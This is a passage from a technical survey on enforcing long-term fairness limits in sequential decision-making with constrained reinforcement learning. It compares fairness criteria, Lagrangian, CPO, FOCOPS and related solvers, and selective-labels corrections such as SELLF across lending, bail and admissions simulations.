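The proof relies on two strong assumptions. First, every state can follow every other state in a single step with at least some fixed probability, which is false in a model where credit scores move one level at a time. Second, the best fair policy gives both approval and refusal at least some minimum probability for every applicant, but the best policies under a few linear limits usually choose one action with certainty in almost every state.

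The optimisation in step 2 is also hard because it has quadratic constraints. Problems of this type are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all of them quickly. The constraints are quadratic because the lender doesn't see the whole state, not because of the number of steps. The lender must treat qualified and unqualified applicants with the same features alike, which is a condition on ratios of occupancy shares. If the lender saw the whole state, demographic parity at every step would be linear in the occupancy measure.

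The method was tested on a simulation based on credit scores, with five score levels and eight steps. The lender had a strong incentive to discriminate, because a repaid loan earned nine times as much from one group as from the other at the same score. For a given reward, the method produced smaller gaps than adding a penalty for the squared gap to the lender's objective.

### When equal rates give unequal totals

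Even exact parity between groups at every step can leave a large difference over time if the mix of applicants changes. Suppose everyone who applies for a loan is qualified, and the lender refuses everyone in January and approves everyone in February. The groups have equal approval rates in each month, but if one group applies mostly in January and the other mostly in February, the second group has a much higher approval rate over the two months.

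| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in January | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Approved in February | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Approved overall | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The two groups have the same approval rate as each other in each month, and each group's two monthly rates average 50%. Yet over the two months, 90% of applicants from A got a loan, compared with 10% of those from B.

In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) use a similar example to argue for summing over time before dividing. They define a group's *supply* as the benefit it receives and its *demand* as the benefit it needs. For equality of opportunity in lending, supply is the number of loans to people who would repay, and demand is the number of applicants who would repay. The group's long-term benefit rate is its expected discounted supply divided by its expected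 discounted demand. The limit applies to the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. They call this criterion ELBERT, for "equal long-term benefit rate".

They object to averaging the monthly rates mainly because it gives applicants unequal weight. One more loan to group B would raise its rate by 1.1 percentage points in January, when 90 of its members applied, but by 10 points in February, when ten applied. A lender can therefore raise B's average with the fewest extra loans by approving people in months when few of them apply.

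This is a good argument for lending, where the number of applicants varies. Xu and colleagues also use it against Wen and colleagues' definition, but in Wen's model everyone faces a decision in every round. Demand for loans is therefore constant, so both ways of calculating the rate give the same answer for demographic parity.

An unequal total also does not always show that the lender has treated a group badly. The lender in the example may have had no money to lend in January. If it had money but waited for the month when most applicants came from A, the same numbers would be evidence of discrimination.

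### How to optimise a ratio

The difference between two ratios isn't a sum of costs, so Xu and colleagues note that standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning don't apply directly. They use a penalty, subtracting a multiple of the squared difference from the lender's return. Their method then improves the policy in small steps, which requires knowing how a small change in the policy affects each group's rate. The quotient rule from calculus gives

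$$\nabla\left(\frac{S_g}{D_g}\right) = \frac{\nabla S_g}{D_g} - \frac{S_g\,\nabla D_g}{D_g^2}$$

where $S_g$ and $D_g$ are the group's total supply and demand, and ∇ stands for the effect of a small change in the policy. Supply and demand are each ordinary expected totals, so standard methods can estimate every term on the right.

For group B in the example, supply is 10 and demand is 100. An extra loan raises B's rate by about 1/100, or 1 percentage point, and an extra qualified applicant lowers it by about 10/100², or 0.1 points. The method rewards or penalises decisions in these proportions and recalculates the proportions as the policy changes, so in effect its cost depends on the policy.

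A designer who knows the transition probabilities can also turn the ratio limit into ordinary cost limits by using a common level $v$, as with overlapping groups. If rates may differ by at most δ, each group must satisfy

$$\left(v - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) D_g \;\le\; S_g \;\le\; \left(v + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) D_g$$

For a fixed $v$, both inequalities are linear in the occupancy measure. The designer can solve the problem for several values of $v$, such as 0%, 1% and 2%, and keep the most profitable solution.

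In 2024 Xu and colleagues reported good results in three simulations. In lending, the difference in rates was 0.02, 87.5% lower than for a policy trained only on reward. In vaccination, the difference was 0.01, with no loss of reward. In the third simulation, the system divided 30 units of attention among five sites to detect incidents, and the method achieved the smallest difference and the highest reward of the four methods compared. But in 2026 Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a setting where the lender sees repayment only for approved applicants, and the difference was 0.30, against a limit of 0.05.

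The ratio also does not measure the level of demand. If 100 people in a group are qualified and ten get loans, the rate is 10%. If refusals then harm the others' finances and only 50 people remain qualified, the rate rises to 20% with the same ten loans. In the vaccination example, two groups can have the same ratio of vaccinations to new infections while one has ten times as many infections. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding terms to the objective to keep demand from getting too high or too low.

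### Where people end up

A designer who cares about how people fare can instead limit a gap in their circumstances, such as wealth or credit scores. Lear and Zhang's total gain in qualifications is one such measure. Without discounting, the gains at each step add up to the final level minus the starting level.

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) compare a limit on circumstances with a limit on decisions in *Simulating Eutopia*. They simulate a lender serving 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with the men richer at the start. A repaid loan makes the borrower richer. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently had more approvals. The lender's objective penalizes the gap between men and women, with a weight that rises while there is a gap and falls once it closes.

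When the penalty applied to the gap in approval rates between creditworthy men and women, the lender closed that gap early. The penalty's weight then fell to its minimum, and the lender went back to maximising profit. Approval rates stayed nearly equal, but men applied four times as often as women and got four times as many loans per person. The final gap in average wealth was 1,087, close to the 1,181 when the lender ignored fairness. When the penalty applied to the wealth gap, the final gap was 46.5, because men's and women's wealth kept tending to diverge, which kept the penalty active.

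Those figures come from a learning method that accounts for how its decisions affect who applies. An ordinary method with the same penalty on the wealth gap overcorrected, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's.

The simulation favours a limit on wealth in one respect, because a default never makes a borrower poorer. The lender can therefore narrow the gap by lending more freely to women without harming anyone, whereas lending too freely does cause harm in the model of Liu and colleagues.

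Measuring wealth did not always work better, either. Palit and colleagues also tried rewarding the lender for improving either the wealth or the approval rate of whichever group was worse off. The final wealth gap averaged 3,082 when the reward used wealth and only 208 when it used the approval rate. But the standard deviation in the second case was 1,329 over ten runs, which is impossible if all ten gaps are positive. Men must have ended up richer in some runs and women in others, so the average is small partly because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out.

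### Rules that depend on the past

Taking turns is a simple fair rule, but a policy with no record of past turns cannot follow it. Suppose two children want the one doughnut available each day. If the state doesn't record who got the last one, the best the policy can do is toss a coin. On average, both children then get the same number of doughnuts, but after 100 days the gap between them averages about eight. If the state does record who got the last doughnut, the policy can alternate, and neither child is ever more than one ahead.

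*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) studies rules of this kind. In one example, two countries are each to receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. The totals are equal, but under the first plan A is 40,000 doses ahead after two months, when early doses could save lives.

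They therefore distinguish rules by when they check what each person or country has received so far:

- **Long-term** fairness checks only at the end.
- **Periodic** fairness checks at regular intervals, such as every month.
- **Anytime** fairness checks after every step.
- **Bounded** fairness checks when a chosen event occurs, such as the delivery of another million doses.

The designer also chooses how to combine the checks. Averaging them lets a good month make up for a bad one, but counting only the worst check does not.

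Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle a fairness rule that depends on past events if the state includes a memory of the relevant ones. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the measure of how everyone is doing takes a finite number of values and a finite-state machine can track it. A record of who got the most recent doughnut meets this condition, but a running count in a process that never ends does not, because it can grow forever. In a process with a fixed number of steps, the memory is always finite but may be very large.

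A larger state slows learning, since the system has to learn what to do for every possible memory. Alamdari and colleagues reduce this problem by reusing each real step to work out what would have followed if the memory had contained different counts. This takes no further trials because the designer wrote the rule for updating the memory. In simulations of a doughnut shop and a lender, their method produced fairer results than the other learning methods they tried.

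*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proposes keeping a running total of each person's benefits that gives less weight to older ones. At each step, the method multiplies the previous total by a factor between 0 and 1, then adds the new benefit. If the factor is 0.99 and nobody can receive more than 1 per step, the total can never exceed 100. A discounted cost limit does the reverse, giving the greatest weight to the earliest gaps.

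One experiment tested this on a system that gives two resources at each step to two of ten recipients, two of whom usually benefit more than the rest. With a full memory of past benefits, the system learned to share fairly over runs of up to 500 steps. Over 10,000 steps, it did no better than a system with no memory, while systems with a fading memory still learned to share fairly.

The failure may be partly due to how the full memory stored the past. One of Alamdari and colleagues' two fairness measures is the total received by the worst-off recipient. Under this measure, who should come next depends on the differences between recipients' totals, so adding 1,000 to every total changes nothing. They tested memories that subtract the smallest total from all the others, and under a fair policy the resulting numbers stay small however long the process runs.

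A fading memory also changes what the rule requires. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit from 22 steps ago counts for less than a tenth of a new one, so the system soon stops compensating people for past neglect. This may be reasonable when someone joins late, because with a full memory a newcomer could receive everything until they caught up with people who had been there for years. But Kumar and Yeoh note that a full memory is especially relevant in areas such as long-term health care and education funding, where addressing historical disparities is important.

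## How is a policy that respects the limits computed or learned?

The linear program for group parity finds the best fair policy exactly, but only if the designer knows the transition probabilities and can list every state. A lender who records ten features of each applicant, with ten possible values each, has ten billion states. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) therefore reserve linear programming for small, known models and look for a method that learns from experience.

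In larger problems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in an applicant's details and gives the probability of each action. The network has thousands or more adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. It makes decisions, usually in a simulation, and a learning method then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the return. This direction is the *policy gradient*.

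To estimate it, the method asks how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in the same state. This difference is the *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy. If lending to an applicant has an expected return of 12 and the policy's expected return from that state is 10, lending has an advantage of $12 - 10 = 2$, so the update makes lending more likely. Each cost function also has an advantage, written $A_C$.

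### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns a limit into a penalty whose weight adjusts itself. The weight is a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big]$$

Training alternates between two steps.

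1. **Policy step.** Keep λ fixed and improve the policy, using reward minus λ times cost as the reward.
2. **Multiplier step.** Measure the cost of the new policy. Raise λ if the cost is above the threshold $d$ and lower it if the cost is below, but never let λ become negative.

The policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes the method easy to add to existing software. Parity needs two multipliers, one on the signed cost and one on its negative. Suppose the groups are the same size, so a loan to group A has a signed cost of 2 and a loan to group B has a signed cost of −2. If the multiplier on the signed cost is 3 and the other is zero, the policy step subtracts 6 from the lender's reward for every loan to A and adds 6 for every loan to B.

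Andam and colleagues point out that training with a fixed penalty is the same method without the multiplier step. A good fixed weight can be hard to find. For example, Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred enormous costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

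But an adjustable weight responds only after a violation has occurred. Suppose a lender's profit depends on the gap $g$ between two groups' approval rates and equals $40g - 50g^2$. The most profitable gap is 0.4, and the limit is 0.2. With weight $λ$ on the gap, the best gap is $0.4 - λ/100$, so the right weight is 20. Each policy step moves the gap halfway to the best gap for the current weight, and each multiplier step adds $60(g - 0.2)$ to $λ$. If both steps use the previous values of $g$ and $λ$, training goes as follows.

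| Updates | Gap | Weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 32 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 27 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 11 | 0.26 | 14 |

After three updates, the weight is already too high, but it keeps rising because the gap is still above the limit. The gap then falls to less than half the limit. By the ninth update, the gap is exactly at the limit, but the weight is now too low, so the gap rises above the limit again. These swings shrink and eventually stop. Adjusting the weight at a sixth of this speed avoids them, but the gap is then still 0.27 after ten updates.

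Starting with a high weight doesn't reliably solve this. In simple tasks, Achiam and colleagues found that an initial weight of 1,000 kept costs within the limit but could substantially reduce the return. The weight can also become too low later in training. Their four-legged robot roughly respected its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its costs then jumped because running required a higher weight, and the weight took time to rise.

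Oscillation can also arise when the best fair policy has to randomise. For any fixed λ, the policy step solves an ordinary MDP, so at least one of its best policies picks a definite action in every state. In the earlier example of assigning members of the minority to one of two paths, a policy step run to completion could send them all down one path and, after λ changes, send them all down the other, though neither policy would be fair.

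### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues avoid the delay by calculating the multiplier afresh at every update. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it:

$$J_C(\pi_\text{new}) \approx J_C(\pi_\text{old}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]$$

The average is over states that the old policy visits and actions that the new policy would take there. The data for this are already available, but the prediction ignores the fact that the new policy will visit different states. It is therefore reliable only for small changes. CPO uses it in this way:

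1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost and the advantages for reward and cost.
2. Among policies close to the current one, find the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the threshold. "Close" means that the average difference in action probabilities, on a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most δ. This set of policies is the *trust region*.
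3. Check the result against the sampled data, and shorten the step if it breaks the limit.
4. If no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet the limit, ignore reward and take the step that reduces the cost fastest.

CPO makes the search in step 2 manageable by treating the reward and cost as linear functions of the parameters and the divergence as a quadratic function. It then has to solve for only one multiplier per cost limit and one for the trust region, however many parameters the network has.

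Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution to step 2 exceeds the threshold by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. This guarantee can be weak. Suppose the limit is a gap of 0.1 per round, δ is 0.01 and $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the threshold for the discounted total is 1, and the bound allows an excess of 1.27. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 10 and the bound allows an excess of 140. If the cost is never more than 1 per step, its total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so in that case the bound guarantees nothing.

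In practice, CPO did much better than the bound guarantees. On simulated robot tasks, it brought the cost almost directly to its limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot the limit. The comparison was reasonably fair because both methods used the same kind of trust region.

CPO remains a starting point for new work, such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). All the SCALES case studies use it as their solver, and Ge and colleagues used a modified version to recommend films. Their policy went well over one of its limits, so good results on robot tasks don't guarantee that a fairness limit will hold.

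### FOCOPS and the solvers of 2026

CPO needs information about the curvature of the divergence, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) uses only gradients. According to Satija and colleagues, it first solves for the update as if every action probability could be set freely, then moves the network towards that solution.

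The free solution has a simple form. It multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends on the advantages:

$$\pi_\text{new}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_\text{old}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

A larger τ makes the change smaller. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of a loan, and the advantages after subtracting the weighted cost are 1 for lending and −1 for refusing. With τ = 5, the new chance is 60%. The network then learns to give probabilities close to these targets.

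The Lagrangian method is still widely used, and researchers are still trying to fix its delay. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a temporary correction to the multiplier whenever the cost is above its limit. The correction depends on how sensitive the cost is to the parameters. If the cost is 0.1 too high and falls by 2 for each unit of change in the parameters, a change of 0.05 is enough to bring it back to the limit. If it falls by only 0.2 per unit, the change must be 0.5. A method that ignores this sensitivity will tend to overshoot in the first case and recover slowly in the second. The correction disappears once the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

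Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 solvers on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. Their method kept the average cost within the limit on all nine. A standard Lagrangian method exceeded it on four, usually slightly. CPO's average cost reached 33.3 on a task where a car must drive to the correct button. On a running task, though, FOCOPS also respected the limit and had a higher return than the new method, 2,871 compared with 2,008.

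None of these tasks involves fairness. Each limits a single harm that is never negative, such as time spent in an unsafe area, while a parity limit has to control a difference that can be positive or negative.

### Changing the advantage

*Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simpler method for fairness. The method adds two penalties to the advantage in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular learning method that discourages large changes to the policy. Let $\Delta_t$ be the measured unfairness at step $t$ and ω the level that the designer tolerates.

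- The **level penalty** is the amount by which $\Delta_t$ exceeds ω.
- The **increase penalty** is the amount by which unfairness grows between this step and the next. It applies only if $\Delta_t$ is already above ω.

Suppose ω is 0.05, the gap between groups is 0.15, and a decision raises the gap to 0.18. The level penalty is 0.10 and the increase penalty is 0.03. A decision that lowers the gap to 0.12 instead has the same level penalty but no increase penalty. The designer sets the weight of each penalty relative to the original advantage.

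The level penalty is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels out on average in a basic policy gradient. PPO's restrictions on large policy changes complicate this, but the policy must still get most of its guidance from the increase penalty. That penalty covers only the next step, so it can discourage a decision that briefly widens the gap but later narrows it.

Yu and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid choosing a trade-off between reward and fairness in advance. However, the designer must tune the penalty weights, and the method does not guarantee that the policy will meet the target ω.

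They compared the method with CPO and with a version of PPO that subtracts unfairness from the reward. In a simulation with six units of attention to divide among ten sites, changing the advantage gave higher return and more fairness than changing the reward. CPO was equally fair but took two to three times as long to train. In a vaccination simulation, changing the advantage was no better than changing the reward. CPO was among the fairest methods there but had the lowest return.

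CPO was also among the fairest methods in simulated lending, but it failed to make a profit. Yu and colleagues observed that profit roughly followed the number of loans. A lender can keep a gap small by making few loans to anyone, so a low gap alone doesn't show that a solver is good.

### When the cost changes with the policy

All these methods work out how a change in policy would affect the cost, and they normally assume that the cost function itself stays the same. Some fairness costs don't. If $c_\pi$ is a policy-dependent cost, its expected total is

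$$J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\Lambda_\pi(s,a)\,c_\pi(s,a)$$

Both factors now depend on the policy, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

$$\nabla J_C = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\Big[\underbrace{c_\pi\,\nabla\Lambda_\pi}_{\text{where the policy goes}} + \underbrace{\Lambda_\pi\,\nabla c_\pi}_{\text{how the cost changes}}\Big]$$

Standard solvers calculate only the first term. Suppose a group has 100 qualified applicants and ten of them get loans, so its benefit rate is 10% and each loan contributes 1/100. A new policy would make one more loan but also bring in ten more qualified applicants. A solver that keeps the contribution at 1/100 predicts a rate of 11%, but the actual rate is 11/110, which is still 10%. If the policy brought in 20 more qualified applicants instead of ten, the solver would still predict 11%, but the rate would fall to 11/120, or about 9.2%.

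Recalculating the cost function after every update only partly helps. The solver then uses the current policy's true cost, so it can detect when the policy is over the limit. But its gradient is still wrong, so it may oscillate or settle on a policy that meets the limit but has a lower reward than the best fair policy. CPO's bound on violations doesn't apply either, because the proof assumes a fixed cost function. Xu and colleagues' method for benefit rates avoids the problem by using the quotient rule to calculate the full gradient.

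In Balakrishnan and colleagues' work, costs can depend on the policy. They report that CPO still performed well in their case studies, but warn that results may vary elsewhere and suggest developing a dedicated solver. In their one-step subsidy simulation, CPO found policies within each threshold, and the best of these typically had a cost just below the threshold.

The three case studies are weak evidence about the missing term because none of them tests the solver on a causal effect that changes as earlier decisions alter people's circumstances. The first subsidy simulation and the bail decisions are one-step problems, in which the weights in a causal cost are fixed and the missing term is therefore zero. The third case study follows two people over ten steps, but it limits the difference between their benefits, not a causal effect.

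### Staying fair while learning

A solver may make many unfair decisions before it finds a fair policy. Satija and colleagues try to prevent this when the lender doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities.

They require a starting policy whose gap is known and strictly below the limit. This is a strong assumption, but they argue that every method needs it. A lender who knows nothing about the environment can't be sure that even the first decisions will be fair. If fairness means equal approval rates, lending to everyone is a suitable starting policy.

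The lender then follows applicants over many rounds of learning, called *episodes*, each with a fixed number of steps. Before each episode, the method does the following:

1. It estimates rewards and transition probabilities from past episodes, along with the uncertainty in these estimates.
2. For each pair of groups, it combines a high estimate of one group's return with a low estimate of the other's. A policy is acceptable only if the difference is within the limit, whichever group gets the high estimate.
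3. If the starting policy itself doesn't pass a stricter version of this test, the data are still too poor, and the lender uses the starting policy for another episode.
4. Otherwise, the lender uses a linear program to find the acceptable policy with the highest optimistic estimate of its own reward.

Suppose a policy has estimated benefits of 0.55 for group A and 0.50 for group B, each uncertain by 0.04, and the limit on the gap is 0.10. A's benefit could be as high as 0.59 and B's as low as 0.46. The gap could be as large as 0.13, so the lender rejects the policy. If more data reduce each uncertainty to 0.02, the largest plausible gap falls to 0.09 and the policy becomes acceptable.

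High estimates for both groups would give 0.59 and 0.54, a gap of only 0.05, because the errors cancel. An ordinary safety problem needs only one cautious estimate of the cost, but a fairness limit compares two uncertain quantities, so the method has to consider errors in opposite directions.

Satija and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, such as 95%, no episode in the entire run violates the limit. They also prove that the total reward lost while learning grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks as learning continues. Time spent on the starting policy adds a fixed loss, which is greater when that policy is closer to the limit.

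The guarantee requires large adjustments for uncertainty. The method adjusts each estimated reward by its statistical uncertainty times a multiplier, which is one more than the number of states times the number of steps. Two groups and five credit scores make 10 states, so with ten steps the multiplier is 101. At 95% confidence, the lender would need more than 20 million observations of the same decision for the same group and score at the same step before the adjustment fell below 0.1.

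In a lending simulation, the method had almost no violations, whether the disadvantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants. A method that used its current estimates as if they were correct lost very little reward but violated the limit many times.

For problems too large for a linear program, Satija and colleagues train a separate neural network for each group and update one network at a time. They tested a version based on FOCOPS and a Lagrangian version, and compared both with ordinary PPO. Neither version has the zero-violation guarantee.

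One experiment used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The three groups were standard robots, robots with larger feet and robots on a surface with more friction. A limit of 10,000 on the difference in returns had no effect. When the limit was 1,000, PPO exceeded it, while both fair versions stayed within it throughout training.

In the other experiment, small and large agents had to find their way through a maze, and only the small ones could fit through a shortcut. The limit on the difference in returns was 0.5. Even the initial random policy got the small agents to the goal faster, so there was no fair policy to start from. All the methods violated the limit early in training, but both fair versions later brought the gap within the limit and kept it there. They did so partly by delaying the small agents' progress until the large ones had learned to reach the goal.

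The FOCOPS version earned only slightly more than the Lagrangian one. The robot tasks test whether a solver can keep two returns close together, but Satija and colleagues acknowledge that fairness isn't a natural concern in such tasks.

### Changing the problem instead of the solver

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues change the rewards and observations that the learning algorithm receives, but not the algorithm itself. They compare this to a government regulating banks. A bank still pursues its own interests, but the rules make fair lending the best way to do so.

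Their method, called Bisimulator, uses a bisimulation metric to measure how much two people's rewards and future states differ. They prove that under a given policy, the difference between two people's expected returns can't be greater than this distance. If the distance between members of different groups is zero, their returns are equal. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and match people from different groups by rank, so that an applicant from the top quarter of one group is compared with one from the top quarter of the other.
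2. Learn a correction to the reward that makes matched people's rewards more similar.
3. If permitted, adjust the observations to make their future states look more similar. For example, the lender's records might show a larger rise in credit score when someone from the disadvantaged group repays a loan. The person's real chance of repaying stays the same.
4. Train the policy on the altered problem with any standard algorithm.

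The table gives results from a lending simulation. Among applicants who would repay, recall is the share who get a loan, and the recall gap is the difference in recall between the groups. ELBERT is the method of Xu and colleagues.

| Method | Lender's return | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness limit | 3,869 | 0.54 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3,440 | 0.25 |
| PPO with the advantage penalties of Yu and colleagues | 3,366 | 0.06 |
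| ELBERT | 3,636 | 0.02 |
| Bisimulator, rewards and observations | 3,583 | 0.00 |
| Bisimulator, rewards only | 3,568 | 0.00 |

Changing the observations made almost no difference, so the corrected reward seems to be enough here. The Lagrangian method is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its limit applied to the groups' returns, not to recall. The results also cast doubt on Yu and colleagues' finding that their fair lender earned more than unconstrained PPO. Here the same method earned less on average, although its results varied widely between runs.

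Bisimulator's recall was 1.00 for both groups, meaning that everyone who would have repaid got a loan. Recall doesn't count loans to people who default, so a lender who approved every applicant would also have a recall of 1.00.

In a simulation of college admissions, where some applicants could pay to raise their test scores, PPO admitted only 22% of the disadvantaged applicants who would have succeeded. Bisimulator admitted all of them, and the college's return was about the same.

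Bisimulator is closer to the Lagrangian approach than its description as "unconstrained" suggests. Both train an ordinary algorithm on a reward that includes a correction for group. The Lagrangian method adjusts its correction until the policy meets a chosen limit, whereas Bisimulator has no threshold to set. Bisimulator's proof also has a gap, because training reduces a distance measured with the corrected rewards and altered observations, and equal returns in the altered problem don't guarantee equal returns in the original one. The case for the method therefore depends on the simulations.

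## Can a policy meet the measured limit and still be unfair?

A solver can control only the cost that the designer gives it. Equality of opportunity compares applicants who would repay, but a lender can observe repayment only on the loans it grants. Similarly, employers never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed, and judges never see whether a detained person would have reoffended. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*.

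An unfair policy can meet the limit if the lender takes the shortcut of measuring the gap only among approved applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that for equality of opportunity this gap is always zero, because the approval rate among approved applicants is 100% in every group. A lender could approve 90% of creditworthy applicants from one group and 10% from the other, and the measured gap would still be zero. The constraint therefore has no effect, and the solver simply maximises profit.

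The shortcut also fails for two other criteria. *Qualification parity* requires the same share of each group to be qualified, and *accuracy parity* requires decisions to be correct equally often in each group. For example, a lender that approves only near-certain repayers will find its approved applicants equally creditworthy in both groups, even if the groups as a whole differ. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it counts approvals, which the lender always sees.

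A simulated diagnostic algorithm in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (2023) had a similar problem. Black patients got less follow-up and treatment, which made the algorithm seem to work better for them than it did. Efforts to collect more data and improve the algorithm then slowed too early.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

A lender can instead train a second model to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It then measures the gap using real outcomes for approved applicants and predictions for everyone else. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how prediction errors distort the result. For qualification parity,

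$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + (r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gap between groups 1 and 0, and $\tilde\Delta$ is the gap the lender observes. For each group, $r$ is the rejection rate and $\epsilon$ is the average prediction error among rejected applicants, which is positive if the model overestimates repayment. Only rejected applicants have predicted outcomes, so the average error for the whole group is $r\epsilon$. For accuracy parity, the formula subtracts the bracket because overestimating repayment makes correct rejections look like mistakes.

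Suppose 75% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 are creditworthy, a true gap of 0.15. The lender rejects 20% of group 1 and overestimates the repayment rate of those rejected by 0.05, which adds 0.01 to the group's figure. It rejects 60% of group 0 and overestimates their rate by 0.20, which adds 0.12. The observed gap is 0.15 + 0.01 − 0.12 = 0.04. The policy therefore meets a limit of 0.05, although the true gap is three times that limit.

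For equality of opportunity, the error multiplies each group's rate instead of adding to it. Suppose 50 of a group's 100 applicants would repay. The lender approves 30 applicants, 25 of whom repay, so it has approved 50% of the creditworthy ones. If the model predicts that only 5 of the 70 rejected applicants would have repaid, when 25 would have, the lender calculates a rate of 25/(25+5), or 83%. If the lender correctly measures the other group's rate as 85%, it sees a gap of about 2 points when the true gap is 35.

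Without any predictions, the lender knows only that between 0 and 70 of the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the rate of 50% could have been anything from 26% to 100%.

The decomposition leads to a half-threshold rule. If the limit on the true gap is ω, the lender should keep the observed gap and the error term $r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0$ each within ω/2 in size. The true gap is at most the sum of their sizes, so it can't exceed ω. With a limit of 0.05, each part may be at most 0.025 in size. In the first example, the observed gap of 0.04 and the error term of −0.11 are both too large. For equality of opportunity, the rule divides each group's error by its estimated share of creditworthy applicants, and both limits become stricter as overestimates grow.

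### How SELLF learns about rejected applicants

The lender can't apply this rule directly, because it doesn't know how wrong its predictions are for people it rejected. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the error from approved applicants, including those whom earlier policies accepted during training, and give more weight to those who resemble the rejected ones. If people with low scores make up 40% of rejected applicants but only 5% of approved ones, each approved applicant with a low score counts eight times. The weighting requires *overlap*, meaning that anyone the lender might reject must have had some chance of approval before.

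They also derive an upper bound on the error, which tightens as the lender approves more people and loosens as approved and rejected applicants become less alike. The proof is incomplete because it limits how far the model can overestimate repayment but not how far it can underestimate it. An underestimate hid the 35-point gap above. A matching bound on underestimates would fix the proof.

Their learning method, SELLF, repeats three steps:

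1. Make decisions, record whether approved applicants repay, and predict the outcome for each rejected one.
2. Retrain the prediction model on approved applicants, using the weights.
3. Improve the policy with PPO. One penalty applies when the observed gap exceeds half the limit, and another grows as approved and rejected applicants become less alike.

The second penalty keeps SELLF approving some uncertain applicants, whose repayments supply data that the prediction model lacks. The penalty depends on each group's rejection rate and on the average squared weight, so the policy can reduce it by approving more of these applicants. In a lending test without this penalty, the largest weight rose above 150 for the disadvantaged group, compared with about 10 for the other group, so a few people could dominate the estimate. The strongest penalty tested also did badly, because the lender approved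 too many people who couldn't repay.

SELLF encourages the conditions in the theorem but doesn't check that the policy meets them. The case for it therefore rests on simulations.

### Results in three simulations

The simulations take their starting populations from real data, but Valdrighi and colleagues chose the rules for how people respond to decisions. The limit on disparity is 0.05.

- **Lending** uses ten credit-score levels for Black and white borrowers. A repaid loan raises the score by one level and a default lowers it by one. Repayment earns the lender 0.2 and default costs 0.8. The criterion is equality of opportunity.
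- **Bail** uses the ages and prior offences in the COMPAS data. Releasing someone who doesn't reoffend earns 0.1, and releasing someone who does costs 0.9 and adds to that person's record. The criterion is accuracy parity.
- **School admissions** uses data on 10,000 candidates for Brazil's national exam. A preparatory programme chooses students, and taking part raises their chance of passing later. The criterion is qualification parity.

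The table gives the reward and the true disparity, which was not available to most of the methods. The rewards include the 1,000 units each decision-maker starts with. "Advantage penalties" refers to Yu and colleagues' method.

| Method | Lending: disparity | Lending: reward | Bail: disparity | Bail: reward | School: disparity | School: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness limit | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 999 | 0.15 | 1,220 |
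| Advantage penalties | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 839 | 0.14 | 1,203 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 0.13 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 1,162 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 0.12 | 758 | 0.18 | 1,211 |
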